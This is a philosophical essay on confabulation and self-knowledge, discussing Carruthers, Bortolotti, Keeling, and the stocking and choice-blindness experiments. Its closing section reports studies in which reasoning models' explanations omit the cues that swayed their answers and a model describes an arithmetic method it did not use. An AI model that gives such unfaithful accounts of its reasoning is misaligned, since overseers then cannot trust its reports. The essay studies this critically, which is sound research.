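In *Confabulation and Introspection*, Andreotta (2020) accepts step 1 but rejects step 3. He agrees that people sometimes say they have beliefs or intentions they lack, but he denies that their errors show the pattern Carruthers finds. Without that pattern, the argument is much weaker, because people with direct access to their attitudes could still sometimes be wrong about them.

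Choice blindness fits Carruthers's description quite well. An observer who saw the experimenter hand over a photograph and heard the participant praise it would also conclude that the participant preferred that face. But Carruthers says that people should err "whenever" they have cues that would mislead them about others, and they often don't err. In Strandberg and colleagues' surveys, participants corrected about half of the altered answers. An observer who saw only the altered answers would have no reason to correct any of them.

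Carruthers could reply that the participants had other cues, such as an inner "no, that's wrong" when they read the statement. This is plausible, but it makes the prediction much weaker. The theory would then fit the results whether or not the misleading cues influenced participants, since anyone who resisted them could be said to have interpreted better cues. To test the theory, an experimenter would need to know beforehand which private cues each participant had.

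Fernandez raises a different objection about the essay experiments. People don't work out a stranger's opinion from how good or bad they themselves feel, so an error that comes from wanting to feel better doesn't seem to be an error of mindreading. Carruthers answers that the students' discomfort influences what they say, though they don't treat it as evidence, and that they then misinterpret their own words as an outsider would. This preserves the parallel between interpreting oneself and interpreting others, but mindreading now explains only the last step, in which the students believe what they have said.

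### Rey's tags and Proust's feelings of ease

Rey thinks that some attitudes carry internal tags, like the file extensions ".doc" and ".jpg", from which a person can know that she is doubting rather than hoping. He accepts that people often interpret themselves too. He thinks they confabulate when they fail to attend to the tags, just as people concentrating on one object can miss another in plain view. Confabulation therefore doesn't prove that people can't detect the tags.

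Carruthers objects that inattention could explain any error after the fact. He compares the tags to fairies at the bottom of the garden that vanish whenever anyone looks for them. Rey replies that the appeal to inattention isn't ad hoc, because wishes, expectations and misleading cues distract people from what is in front of their eyes and should distract them from their tags too. If so, both theories predict errors in the same situations, and more examples of confabulation won't show which is right. Carruthers's theory still has the advantage of needing only one mechanism.

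A better test would direct people's attention to their attitudes without giving them new outward evidence, and Rey should expect them to make fewer errors. The students whom Petitmengin and colleagues interviewed detected far more swaps, but the interview also refreshed their memory of the faces and could have given them more inner speech and imagery to interpret.

Rey's own evidence comes from what he calls meditative cases. He describes lying awake with an ache in his leg and an advertising jingle and images of Paris in his head, when he suddenly remembers an argument with a neighbour. He can't tell from the memory alone whether he resents her remarks, feels guilty or ashamed about his own, or is irritated with the city for not marking the boundary between their properties. Yet he has no doubt which it is. He thinks he could not know this so reliably from images and sensations.

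Carruthers first questions how reliably people know their own attitudes while their minds wander. There is little evidence about how often they are right, because they forget most of what they think at those times. He adds that people hear doubt, hope and fear in a friend's voice on the telephone, and that they can hear the same attitudes in their own inner speech. Emotions also come with small facial movements, which people can feel. And an emotional image may arrive with a concept such as "wrong" or "threatening" already attached, much as people see an object as a car.

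Carruthers's suggestion that a concept can arrive with an image and reveal the emotion brings him closer to Rey, because such a concept would do much of what Rey's tags were meant to do. The remaining difference is that Carruthers treats the concept as part of a sensory experience, which the mindreading faculty must still interpret, while Rey's tags are not sensory.

Joëlle Proust answers the demand in step 5 more directly. She distinguishes judgements based on how easy a task feels from those based on a theory about the task. People tend to rely on the feeling of ease when they are distracted, in a good mood or not very interested, and on theory when the matter is important to them or they have reason to distrust the feeling. In one experiment she cites, people who learned pairs of items at their own pace correctly judged that they were less likely to remember the pairs they had spent longest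 on. People who only watched someone else learn assumed that more study meant better memory.

This is an observer comparison, and the learners did better. Carruthers replies that the learners' mindreading faculty, unlike the observers', had a chance to pick up the connection from experience. He also says that a feeling of ease is not in itself knowledge of an attitude. It can make someone go on studying without thinking about her own mind, and she has to interpret the feeling before she can learn from it that she is confident. Proust's experiment is therefore compatible with both views, but her distinction shows that step 5 is not an impossible demand.

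A simpler proposal would be that people introspect what they are attending to now and interpret everything else. The experiments with stockings, faces and shovels would mostly fit this, because they concern causes or past choices. The essays and altered surveys are harder to fit, because they concern people's current opinions. The proposal's success therefore depends on whether those people misreported their opinions or changed them, which is where Carruthers and Murphy disagree.

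### Six predictions

Rimkevičius lists six predictions that distinguish the theory from its rivals. Each suggests a result that would count against it:

| Carruthers's prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| People attribute an attitude to themselves only if they have a sensory cue | Reliable reports of thoughts that come without words, images or feelings |
| Children learn to attribute a given mental state to themselves and to others together | Children who can do one but not the other |
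| Disorders that impair one ability impair the other, and both use the same brain regions | A disorder that impairs only one |
| Without training, people monitor their attitudes unreliably and control them only through something like behaviour | Reliable monitoring, or direct control, without training |
| Cues that would mislead people about others also mislead them about themselves | Errors that have nothing to do with such cues |
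| Animals can attribute a given state both to themselves and to others, or to neither | A species that can do only one |

He concludes that the theory has survived, since its supporters have a reasonable answer to every challenge, though some answers are better than others.

Some of the best new evidence comes from a study of autism that Carruthers helped to run. People who did worse at explicitly judging their own uncertainty also did worse at judging other people's mental states, whether or not they were autistic. On tasks that required them only to act on their uncertainty, autistic people did as well as anyone else. These results fit the idea that people use the same faculty to judge themselves and others. They don't show that the faculty receives only sensory information, since a single faculty could have direct access to one's own attitudes and indirect access to other people's.

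The prediction about sensory cues is difficult to test. The psychologist Russell Hurlburt gives people a beeper that goes off at random and asks them what was in their minds just before. Some report a definite thought with no words or images. Carruthers replies that they may have forgotten a fleeting image, or that the beep may have masked it, and that people's reports of such thoughts are inconsistent. He may be right, but if so, hardly any report could count against the prediction. Rimkevičius adds that in a small pilot study, people resting in a scanner had as many sensory experiences as usual, which helps Carruthers somewhat with Rey's meditative cases.

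Great apes are a more serious problem. In one experiment, apes helped a person in a way that suggested they understood that he had a false belief, but nobody has shown that apes can attribute false beliefs to themselves. Rimkevičius answers that the core of the prediction is only that self-knowledge didn't evolve first, so a species might read other minds for some time before it can read its own. This revision is sensible but gives up half of the prediction. He also suggests giving the animal evidence less weight, because the theory could be right about humans even if it is wrong about apes.

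One neurological patient made inappropriate movements with both hands, but said that he intended only those of the right hand. If his mindreading faculty was working, it is unclear why he disowned the left hand's movements, and if it was damaged, it is unclear why he accepted the right hand's movements as his own. Rimkevičius admits the difficulty, but points out that a damaged introspective mechanism would explain the difference no better.

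The evidence for mistaken reports of decisions has changed since 2011. Rimkevičius concedes that two experiments on which Carruthers relied heavily had too many problems with their methods. Better experiments have since shown that people sometimes deny making a decision that they did make. As evidence that people also report decisions they never made, he cites choice blindness, in which people accept that they decided on one thing when they had decided on another. But those participants were looking back at a choice after being given false evidence about it, rather than misreporting a decision as they made it.

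Rimkevičius also considers Sophie Keeling's proposal that people misreport their reasons because they want to meet an obligation to explain themselves knowledgeably. He replies that this desire could work through self-interpretation, and that her proposal doesn't explain why people also misidentify causes that nobody would offer as reasons.

### Making all self-attribution interpretive

Carruthers's theory makes an exception for sensations and images, which people can know without interpretation. Some of his critics think he should not have made this exception. Langland-Hassan (2009), in *Metacognition without introspection*, argues that the system Carruthers describes for reading other minds could handle all self-knowledge, without special access to any mental state. David Pereplyotchik, drawing on the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, likewise holds that people attribute every mental state to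 themselves, even pains and images, by applying an everyday theory of the mind. He rejects the way Carruthers separates sensory states from attitudes.

Carruthers defends the separation by arguing that a person's own experiences reach her mindreading faculty in a way that nobody else's could. But a person can have an image available without judging that it is an image. Carruthers himself gives the example of a man with schizophrenia who mistakes his own inner speech for a celebrity telling him to kill his mother. The man knows that he is experiencing words, but not that they are his own thoughts. This seems to be a mistake about a sensory state, which suggests that recognising inner speech as inner speech may take some interpretation.

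Confabulation does not support Pereplyotchik's view, even if it is right. The stocking shoppers, the Swedish voters and P.S. misreported reasons, opinions and choices, but none of them reported a pain that they did not have. Anyone who extends self-interpretation to sensations needs a separate argument, and extending it on theoretical grounds also gives up the contrast between attitudes and sensations that made the evidence about attitudes interesting.

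### If people cannot tell when they are confabulating

A person could reject Carruthers's theory and still worry about self-knowledge. In *A Problem for Self-Knowledge*, Scaife (2014) examines the assumption that people have direct access to how they make decisions. Scaife mentions a common defence, that confabulation is relatively rare and people usually do have direct insight, but objects that a person cannot tell from within which of her explanations are confabulated. Even if most of them come from real insight, she cannot pick those out.

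How much this matters depends on how often people confabulate. Suppose that a woman gives 1,000 reports about herself, that 100 are confabulated and that all of them feel the same to her. Suppose also that the other 900 are true. If *t* is the proportion of confabulated reports that happen to be true, then the proportion of all her reports that are true is:

0.9 + (0.1 × *t*)

If all hundred confabulated reports are false, 90% of her reports are true. If a fifth of the confabulated ones are true by luck, the figure is 92%. She can no longer be certain of any particular report, because she can't tell which ones are confabulated. But her reports are still reliable, and if she knows nothing else about a report, she should be at least 90% confident that it is true.

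Any difference in feeling between confabulated and sound reports would help her, so Fiala and Nichols's observation would be useful even if hesitation were a very imperfect sign of confabulation. If she hesitated over half of the confabulated reports and a tenth of the others, she would give 860 reports without hesitation, of which 810 (94%) would be sound, and 140 with hesitation, of which 90 (64%) would be sound.

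The errors may also cluster. Suppose that 800 of her reports are about what she wants or believes, that the other 200 are about why she chose something, and that all the confabulation is in the second group:

| Question | Reports | Confabulated | True, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| What do you want or believe? | 800 | 0 | 100% |
| Why did you choose it? | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| All questions | 1,000 | 100 | 90% |

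The overall figure is unchanged, but it is now misleading about both kinds of question. If she knows where the errors are, she can rely on her reports of what she wants and be wary of her explanations, even though both feel the same. Otherwise, she will trust her explanations far too much. Bortolotti's company director might be right about nearly everything else in her life but wrong whenever she explains why she hired a man over a woman.

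Scaife's argument is therefore stronger for particular kinds of question than as a general doubt about self-knowledge. None of the figures above estimates how often people misreport their attitudes in general, and experiments designed to produce errors can't provide that estimate.

### Which thought a person is having

Carruthers says that people attribute to themselves reasons, opinions and decisions that they almost certainly never had. In the altered surveys, for example, the printed statement supplied the content of the opinion, and if participants were wrong, they were wrong about whether they agreed with it. A man who said he favoured permitting surveillance of email knew that he was talking about email.

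None of the confabulation experiments tests whether people are wrong about which thought they are having now. Such a test would need someone who sincerely reported thinking that the train was late when she was thinking that the soup was cold. The experimenter would have to know what she was thinking without relying on her report. Hurlburt asks people what they were thinking when the beeper went off, but he has no independent record of their thoughts to compare with their answers.

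Some people may nevertheless want to use confabulation to cast doubt on the sense that one's thoughts have a definite content, that a person is thinking about cold soup and nothing else. For this they need a further premise: *the sense that a present thought has a definite content comes from the same kind of self-interpretation that produces false reports of attitudes and reasons, and that process would produce the same sense even if the thought had no definite content.*

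Carruthers would accept something like the first half, since he thinks people interpret their own inner speech. But he expects them to get its content right, because the concepts that produced the words are still active when people hear them. The second half doesn't follow from his theory, and the experiments provide no evidence for it. The canvasser has to interpret the voter's words when she tells him that the merger will save money, but she may still mean something definite.

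## Whether naming the wrong cause means not knowing one's reasons

A man buys the more expensive of two white paints because it looks whiter in the shop. It looks whiter only because it stands under a brighter lamp. If he later says he bought it because it was whiter, he is wrong about the paint, but he knows his reason for buying it, even if he does not know that the lamp caused him to think the paint was whiter.

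The same may be true of the stocking shoppers. Most writers who argue from confabulation count the shoppers' answers as false, because the four pairs were identical and position swayed the choice. But position must have swayed it somehow, perhaps by making the last pair seem finer. A shopper who chose that pair because it seemed finer, and said so, gave the interviewer her real reason.

### Sylvia, Roberto and Swati

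Bortolotti imagines three shoppers who choose the rightmost pair in a row of identical stockings and say they chose it because it was the brightest. Sylvia believed it was the brightest before she chose, and chose it for that reason. Roberto chose it because of its position, and came to believe it was the brightest when he had to explain himself. Swati also chose it because of its position, but she took the question as a request to defend her choice. In Bortolotti's view, only Roberto confabulates. Swati's defence is bad because no pair was brighter than the others. Sylvia is mistaken only about the stockings, although she may not realise that she would have thought another pair brightest if the row had been in a different order.

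Bortolotti assumes that the real shoppers were like Roberto, but allows that some may have been like Sylvia or Swati. The survey can't show how many there were of each. Sylvia and Roberto differ in when they came to believe that their pair was the brightest, and the interviewers recorded no beliefs until after the shoppers had chosen. Asking the shoppers when they formed the belief would not have helped much, because someone like Roberto could sincerely give the same answer as someone like Sylvia.

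Keeling (2018), in *Confabulation and rational obligations for self-knowledge*, finds it odd to suppose that identical pairs looked different to people from the start. The task makes this less odd, because asking which pair was the best implied that one of them was, and a person can get slightly different impressions from handling the same fabric twice. Keeling adds that even if Sylvia's reason is real, she gives it too much importance as an explanation. In his 1980 book with Lee Ross, Nisbett similarly allowed that the shoppers might have had the reasons they gave, but called their causal analysis "inadequate or incomplete". That is a much weaker criticism than Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 claim that people may have little or no direct access to how they choose. Nearly every explanation is incomplete, and someone who says he fell because of the ice may be right even if he doesn't mention his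 worn shoes.

### Comparing the pairs in order

The psychologists Newell and Shanks give a more detailed version of this defence in *Unconscious influences on decision making* (2014). They distinguish the proximal cause of a decision, the information that triggers it at the moment of choice, from earlier, distal causes. Suppose a woman orders spinach because she thinks it is healthy, and thinks so because her mother once told her that it contains iron. Even if she has forgotten what her mother said, she can still explain her order correctly. Newell and Shanks therefore hold that a fair test of awareness must ask about the proximal cause. They also want the test to avoid distortions such as a wish to please, take place during the decision or straight after it, and give people the same cues they had when they decided.

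Newell and Shanks think the question about position failed this test. Wilson and Nisbett confirmed in a 1978 report that the shoppers looked at the stockings from left to right. Newell and Shanks suppose that each shopper followed a simple rule of preferring the current pair if it was no worse than the one before. When the pairs are identical, this rule always picks the last one. Position affects the choice only by setting the order in which the shopper looks. They compare her to someone who views flats from Monday to Thursday and takes the one she saw on Thursday. Nobody would say that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced her.

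The shoppers did not always choose the last pair, so they can't all have followed the rule strictly. But a looser version fits the result quite well. Suppose that a shopper compares each new pair with her current favourite, and that either is equally likely to seem better. The last pair then wins half the time, because it has to survive only one comparison. The other chances are:

- third pair: 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4
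- second pair: 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8
- first pair: 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8

The last pair wins four times as often as the first, which is close to the ratio in the stocking study. Other habits could produce the same ratio, so this isn't evidence that the shoppers in the study chose this way. But it shows that looking in order could favour the last pair even if nobody preferred things on the right. Each shopper who chose this way could also truthfully say that her pair had seemed better than the one she compared it with.

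A shopper who followed the strict rule could not say that. She took the last pair because it seemed no worse than the others, so she could truthfully say "I was going by quality" but not "I chose it because it was sheerer." Newell and Shanks note that the rule may lead people to believe, wrongly, that one pair is better. If a shopper formed that belief only after settling on the last pair, she is in Roberto's position, not Sylvia's.

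Newell and Shanks also go too far in saying that people were correct to deny the influence of position. In *The Primacy of Conscious Decision Making*, their reply to critics, they say that a mental state causes a behaviour if the behaviour would not have occurred without it. By that standard, position caused the choice of any shopper who would have taken a different pair from a rearranged row. Her denial was correct if she meant that position wasn't her reason, but not if she meant that it made no difference. The interviewers had asked whether position could have had an effect.

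Sher and Winkielman (2014) agree that poor measures of awareness weaken the evidence for unconscious influences, but think that Newell and Shanks understate that evidence. They also think the way the mind is organised gives reason to expect that people sometimes can't report the processes behind their behaviour. Shanks and Newell answer that many mental states are reportable by their nature, and don't need a further state to detect them. This dispute is about unconscious influence in general, so even if Sher and Winkielman are right, the stocking shoppers may still have compared the pairs in sequence.

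### When there is no reason to find

Louise Antony suggests in *Degraded conditions* (2014) that the survey practically encouraged the shoppers to confabulate, which might explain why they didn't report a rule even if they followed one. The stockings were identical, so nobody had a good reason to prefer one pair. Antony compares the survey to testing colour vision in dim light. People might introspect well when they have a reason, and fall back on theories like those Nisbett and Wilson describe only when they find no reason by introspecting. She extends the point to decisions that the available reasons don't settle and to decisions that emotions influence.

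Antony also says that any reason a shopper gave was bound to be wrong. This doesn't follow, because a false belief can be someone's reason. Sylvia had no good basis for thinking her pair was the brightest, but she chose it because she believed it was.

Her comparison with dim light raises another problem, because people in dim light usually notice that they can't see colours well. The shoppers gave no sign of noticing that they had no reason to report, and neither did P.S. when he explained the shovel. Introspection that is reliable only when there is a reason to find would be much more useful if people could also tell when there wasn't one.

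Antony thought a fair test would be very hard to design, because it needs people who have a reason and an experimenter who knows what it is. The later study of renters by Morris and colleagues comes close, because the homes really differed and the renters' choices showed what mattered to them. As Antony would expect, the renters described their priorities well.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a more recent article in the journal *Philosophy*, criticizes researchers' interpretations of the stocking study for expecting introspection to reveal the causes of a mental process rather than the process itself, and for confusing introspection with reasoning and retrospection. Both criticisms apply quite well to the shoppers. The stockings' position was at most a cause of how the shoppers compared them, and the interviewers asked about the comparison once it was over, so the shoppers had to remember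 it or work it out.

These points undermine the claim that the study proves introspection untrustworthy. They don't show that the shoppers could have introspected the process if someone had asked them in time. To test that, an interviewer would have had to stop a shopper between two pairs, ask what she was doing, and check her answer against something else, such as where she was looking. The complaint about retrospection also makes everyday explanations harder to defend. People nearly always explain a choice after making it, so most of their explanations would be untrustworthy if only introspection in the narrow sense could be trusted.

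### Explanations that remain false

Some false explanations can't be excused this way. In the experiment by Johansson and colleagues, the man who praised a rejected woman's earrings can't be like Sylvia, because the woman he had chosen wore none. P.S.'s answer is also hard to excuse, unless something other than the snow scene guided his left hand to the shovel. The students who said the description of a messy crib had increased a story's impact were wrong too. They were answering a direct question about an influence, so the difference between reasons and causes doesn't excuse their answer.

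Reversed opinions are less clear. Participants in one survey had agreed that an action that might harm the innocent can be morally permissible, and then defended the opposite view by saying that innocent people should never be hurt. Keeling accepts that they may really have changed their minds, but says they would still be wrong about why they held the new view. This doesn't seem right in every case. If a woman thinks about innocent victims and her own argument persuades her, that argument is her reason for the new opinion. She is wrong about how long she has held the opinion, and probably unaware that the altered form prompted her to think of the argument.

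Moral judgements are another disputed case. Jonathan Haidt told people about a brother and sister, Julie and Mark, who sleep together once, use two kinds of contraception, and feel closer afterwards. Most said it was wrong but had trouble explaining why. Some mentioned inbreeding or damage to the relationship, which the story rules out. Haidt thinks that disgust produced the judgement and that people searched for reasons later. Bortolotti notes, however, that they may have had a false belief about the story, or thought that incest breaks a rule and is wrong whatever its consequences.

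Bortolotti therefore turns to experiments by Simone Schnall and colleagues, in which a bad smell or a dirty desk made people's moral judgements harsher without their realising it. The smell has nothing to do with the act being judged, so nobody could offer it as a moral reason. But if the effect is real, the smell might work like the lamp in the paint shop, by making the act seem more harmful. A person could then condemn the act because it seemed harmful. To show that the person was confabulating, an experimenter would need evidence that the apparent harm played no part in the judgement.

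### Knowing an attitude without knowing its origin

Bortolotti concludes that people who confabulate know what their attitudes are but lack important information about how those attitudes arose. Roberto, for example, knows which stockings he prefers. She argues that it would be too demanding for self-knowledge to require knowledge of causes such as implicit biases, which people can't directly experience and usually learn about only from scientific research. She thinks it would also be too demanding to require that a self-report reliably predict what the person does next.

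This is plausible about present attitudes, but people who give a false reason often also misreport a past attitude. When Roberto says that he chose his pair because it was the brightest, he falsely implies that he believed this when he chose it. He still knows his present preference, but his sincerity doesn't prove that he does, as Kate's sincere mistake about her mother shows.

Bortolotti and Scaife disagree about how much confabulation threatens self-knowledge. Scaife stresses that people can't tell their false explanations from their true ones. But both assume that a self-report succeeds by accurately describing a state that was already there. A rival view, which draws on Victoria McGeer's idea of self-regulation, denies that such accuracy explains first-person authority, the special standing people give to one another's self-reports. It holds that this authority depends on whether someone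 can keep her words and actions consistent, either by living up to what she says about herself or by revising it when her behaviour does not match it.

Suppose the voter supported the water merger because of her party, but told the canvasser that she wanted to save money. Over the next year she votes for cheaper services even when her party opposes them. On the self-regulation view, her friends are then entitled to take her word that cost matters to her, because she has made it true. Her later votes don't change why she supported the merger last spring, and the view doesn't claim that they do.

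A person can therefore have authority in this sense while being ignorant of a good deal about herself, though probably not of everything. Someone who was always wrong about the causes of her behaviour would find it hard to control. To keep her word about saving money, for example, the voter needs some idea of what tempts her to break it, including her party's endorsements.

The blog post *Authoring choices and constructing the self* suggests that giving reasons, even confabulated ones, has a related benefit. A reason connects an attitude with a person's other attitudes, so she can later reconsider it in light of new evidence. The voter can check whether the merger saved any money, which she might not do if she had told the canvasser she was just following her party. This would give her some control over her opinion from then on, but no better knowledge of where it came from.

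### Keeling's obligation

Keeling argues that people offer a reason, rather than say they don't know, because they want to have met an obligation to explain their attitudes with reasons they know to be their own. She means a requirement of rationality, not a moral duty. If a man says that Managua is the capital of Nicaragua and a friend asks why he thinks so, the friend expects an answer such as "I read it on a reliable website". The friend would find it strange if he said that a reliable website names Managua as the capital but that this isn't why he believes it. The obligation has exceptions, such as cravings and opinions formed so long ago that people have forgotten the evidence.

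Keeling thinks her theory explains three features of confabulation. People usually invent a motivating reason instead of citing a bias or their upbringing. They do so even when they have no audience, as in experiments where Timothy Wilson and colleagues told people that nobody would read what they wrote. This counts against the idea that people confabulate only to avoid embarrassment. People are also quicker to invent reasons for themselves than for others.

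Keeling acknowledges that nobody has tested this last claim directly, but she cites related evidence. In one study, people describing a conflict with someone close to them gave more reasons for their own behaviour than observers did. In another, Emily Pronin and colleagues gave pairs of people a test of "social intelligence" and told one person in each pair that they had scored above average and the other that they had scored below. Those given the higher score thought more highly of the test. When the researchers described a self-protective bias that could produce this pattern, people were more likely to think the score had swayed the other person's opinion than their own.

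This could be because people have more evidence about themselves, including private thoughts that show no sign of bias. In a later version of the experiment, Pronin and Matthew Kugler gave some participants a report of what the other person had been thinking, but it made hardly any difference. Keeling takes this as evidence that private thoughts don't explain the contrast. However, reading a report of someone's thoughts is not much like having them, and people may trust other people's reports less.

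She suggests that the desire to have met the obligation works through ordinary self-deception. A shopper pays too much attention to the fact that sheerness would be a good reason for choosing stockings. She pays too little attention to the fact that the pairs look alike, or that she doesn't remember thinking about sheerness. Keeling then uses this account to defend distinctive access to reasons, by an argument with four steps:

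1. People who confabulate believe that they are under an obligation to know their reasons.
2. The simplest and most charitable explanation of this belief is that it is true.
3. Agentialism, the view that people know their attitudes partly by making up their own minds, predicts such an obligation. The view that people know themselves only by interpretation does not.
4. So confabulation gives some support to agentialism, and to a distinctive way of knowing one's reasons.

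Step 2 fits badly with the rest of her case. To explain why people want to meet the obligation, she cites evidence that they see themselves too favourably. If so, they might also commonly overestimate how well they can know their own reasons, because it is flattering to do so, and expect too much of one another as a result.

Even if the obligation is real, it doesn't determine how people can meet it. A driver ought to know whether she has enough petrol, and she finds out by reading a gauge that her passenger can see just as well. Someone who only interprets herself could likewise be obliged to do it well. Keeling concedes that other theories might accommodate the obligation, so her argument rests on the claim that agentialism predicts it. But people also need to know one another's reasons to argue, cooperate and assign blame, and that need could produce the same expectation however people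 come to know their own reasons.

Keeling allows that the desire may work by distorting people's inferences about themselves, so even her own explanation of confabulation fits an inferential theory. She defends distinctive access by suggesting that these inferences might take place below the level of the person, as they do in vision, where someone sees a chair without working out that it is there. Carruthers rejects this defence. Keeling also accepts that people may know themselves no more reliably than they know others, since a special method need not be a better one.

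Her theory may well explain why people give a reason when they have none. Whether they know their real reasons in a special way is a separate question. The renters' advantage over observers is more relevant to that question, although inference from private evidence could also explain the advantage.

### Moran and Cox on knowing why

Agentialism owes much to Richard Moran. Like Evans, he holds that someone can answer "do I believe this?" by considering whether it is true. Moran adds that a person who does this is making up his mind, not just finding out about it. According to Keeling, Moran thinks we sometimes insist that a person be able "to speak for his feelings and convictions", and that someone who can't has gone wrong as a rational agent.

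The same procedure might tell people why they believe something. Matthew Boyle argues that anyone who reasons from one claim to another can normally know that he believes the second because of the first. A man who has just looked at a map and concluded that Managua is the capital of Nicaragua knows that the map is his reason. Keeling prefers to say that a person learns why he believes something by considering what reasons there are to believe it.

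This works best when someone is making up his mind at the time. If he formed the belief earlier, the reasons he finds now may not be the ones that led him to it. The voter who followed her party can ask herself what favors the merger, think of the savings, and report them as her reason. She would do the same if the savings had convinced her. Keeling's account of how people come to know their reasons is therefore very close to her account of how they confabulate, in which the shopper assumes that a good reason for preferring a pair must be the reason she preferred it.

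Ryan Cox's account of knowing why, as Keeling describes it, emphasizes this similarity more. Cox treats confabulation as part of a general pattern in which people explain their attitudes by reasons, sometimes correctly and sometimes not, and he thinks it can support agentialism. On his account, the shopper need not be deceiving herself. Keeling objects that the shopper overlooks obvious evidence against her explanation, such as the stockings looking alike, and that this suggests a motive.

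That objection is not very strong. People often overlook evidence because they answer quickly or focus on one possibility, and a shopper stopped during her errands has little need to be right. If Cox is correct, people arrive at false explanations through a procedure they also use when they are right. But this would not make the procedure the same as interpreting someone else. The voter can decide what she thinks about the merger by considering the savings, but she can't work out her sister's opinion that way.

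### A reason that came later

If the voter first thought of the savings when the canvasser asked, they weren't her original reason for supporting the bill, but they may be one of her reasons now. People can hold an opinion for different reasons from the ones that led them to it. "Why did you choose that?" is about a past choice, while "Why do you favour it?" is about a present attitude that may still be changing. Someone could give the same answer to both questions and be wrong only about the past choice.

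People can act for a reason that they put into words only when someone asks. A driver who brakes for a child may mention the child only when her passenger asks why she stopped, but the child was her reason all along. So even if people had no explanation ready before the question, one still needs to know whether the reason they give influenced them at the time.

Shanks and Newell accept that many people may construct their reports after the decision, and that even a report made at the time may describe something that had no effect. They suggest checking whether people's choices follow their reports more closely than their feelings. Their example is the Iowa Gambling Task, in which people choose cards from several decks. A player may correctly explain why one deck is better than another, even though she had been avoiding the worse one because it made her uneasy. Shanks and Newell think existing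 data suggest that reports predict choices better than feelings do, but they want more research. Even a close correlation would not show whether the stated reason had guided the choice or both had come from something else.

A better test would change shoppers' reasons before they choose. In a new stocking survey, an experimenter could tell half of the shoppers that sheer fabric is a sign of quality and the other half that it is a fault. Before the shoppers choose, the experimenter could ask some in each group how sheer each pair seems. Some shoppers could also start at the right-hand end, to separate the effect of a pair's position from the effect of the order in which shoppers examine the pairs.

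| Finding | If sheerness moved them | If they adopted it afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Sheerness ratings before the choice | Ratings already predict the choice | Ratings don't predict it |
| Choices after hearing that sheerness is a fault | They avoid the pair that seems sheerest | They choose as before and give another reason |

Asking for ratings may change what people choose, since it draws attention to sheerness. Comparing shoppers who gave ratings with shoppers who only chose would show whether it did. The instruction about faults could likewise give people a reason they would not otherwise have used. The results would therefore be most convincing if the shoppers who never heard about sheerness showed the same order effect as the rest.

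None of this would work on the voter a year later. If she learns that the merger will save nothing and drops her support, cost is probably her reason now. To find out whether it was her reason last spring, one would have to look at what she did before the canvasser called, such as whether she had supported other bills her party backed that saved no money.

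## Language models that misreport how they reached an answer

Unlike a shopper who has already chosen from a row of stockings, a language model can answer the same question again almost as if for the first time. These models are neural networks that learn from huge amounts of text to write more of it, one word or part of a word at a time. A model normally has no record of earlier conversations when it starts a new one, so a researcher can repeat a question with one detail changed and see whether the answer changes. She can then check the model's explanation against the result.

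An explanation is faithful if it names the factors that produced the answer, whether or not the reasoning it gives is correct. If a model gets a sum wrong because it misread a digit, and its explanation includes the misread digit, the explanation is faithful. If a model copies the right answer from a note in the question and then presents a proof as its explanation, the explanation is unfaithful even if the proof is sound.

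### Adding a cue and looking for it in the explanation

Many models write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers train "reasoning models" to do this at length, often in a separate trace that comes before the answer the user sees. To test this reasoning, a researcher asks a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a cue, such as a remark that a professor favours option C. If the model switches to C, she checks whether the reasoning acknowledges the remark. Over many questions, this gives a rate:

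acknowledgement rate = switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the cue / all answers that the cue switched

If the remark changed the model's answers to 200 questions and the reasoning acknowledged its influence on 50 of them, the rate would be 25%. Questions where the remark made no difference don't count, because there was no influence to acknowledge.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) traces the test to Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023), who added biasing features to their prompts, such as a pattern in the answers' positions or an answer credited to an authority. These features systematically swayed the models' answers, but the models' explanations did not mention them. Position had also swayed the stocking shoppers, who did not mention it either.

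In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops Claude, tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. By Young's account, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged 25% of the hints that influenced its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Explanations that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports rates as low as 25% for some kinds of hint, whereas Young gives 25% as Claude's overall rate.

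Young gave the same six kinds of hint to 12 open-weight reasoning models, whose developers have published the trained networks. The newest dated from late 2025 and early 2026. The study used 498 questions and 41,832 runs, which matches each model answering every question once without a hint and once with each kind of hint (12 × 498 × 7). The hints influenced 10,276 answers. The models' acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on a model's family and training than on its size. Rates were lowest for hints that appealed to consistency (35.5%) and for answers that the user suggested (53.9%), although Young had expected them to be lowest for hints in metadata and hints that exploited the grading.

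These rates depend heavily on what counts as an acknowledgement. Young notes that when three automatic methods classified the same 10,276 cases, their overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. In cases involving a user's suggestion, some of the methods agreed with each other barely more often than chance would predict. The higher figures in 2026 are therefore poor evidence that models have become more faithful since Anthropic's study.

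A keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the visible answers. Young infers that models recognise the influence internally and systematically suppress it, but the figures don't establish this. A keyword match shows that the model mentioned the professor in its trace, not that it credited him with changing its answer, and a short answer leaves out most of what a long trace contains. Still, if a model notes in its trace that the hint points to C and then defends C on other grounds in its answer, it had the information and left it out, whereas the stocking shoppers gave no sign of having such information.

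The shoppers also denied the influence when asked, whereas a model usually fails a cue test if it doesn't mention the cue, even though nobody has asked about it. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A low rate may therefore partly reflect which influences a model tends to mention, rather than which ones it could report.

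### Carrying the one

Researchers can also compare a model's explanation with its internal computation. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a team identified patterns of activity that corresponded to recognisable concepts, traced how these fed into one another, and altered some of them to see what changed. The team found that Claude 3.5 Haiku used two parallel paths to add 36 and 59. One estimated the sum, and the other worked out its last digit. If the estimate is between 88 and 97 and the last digit is 5, for example, the answer must be 95.

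When asked how it got 95, the model described the method children learn at school, adding the 6 and the 9 and carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by simulating explanations people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic without such guidance.

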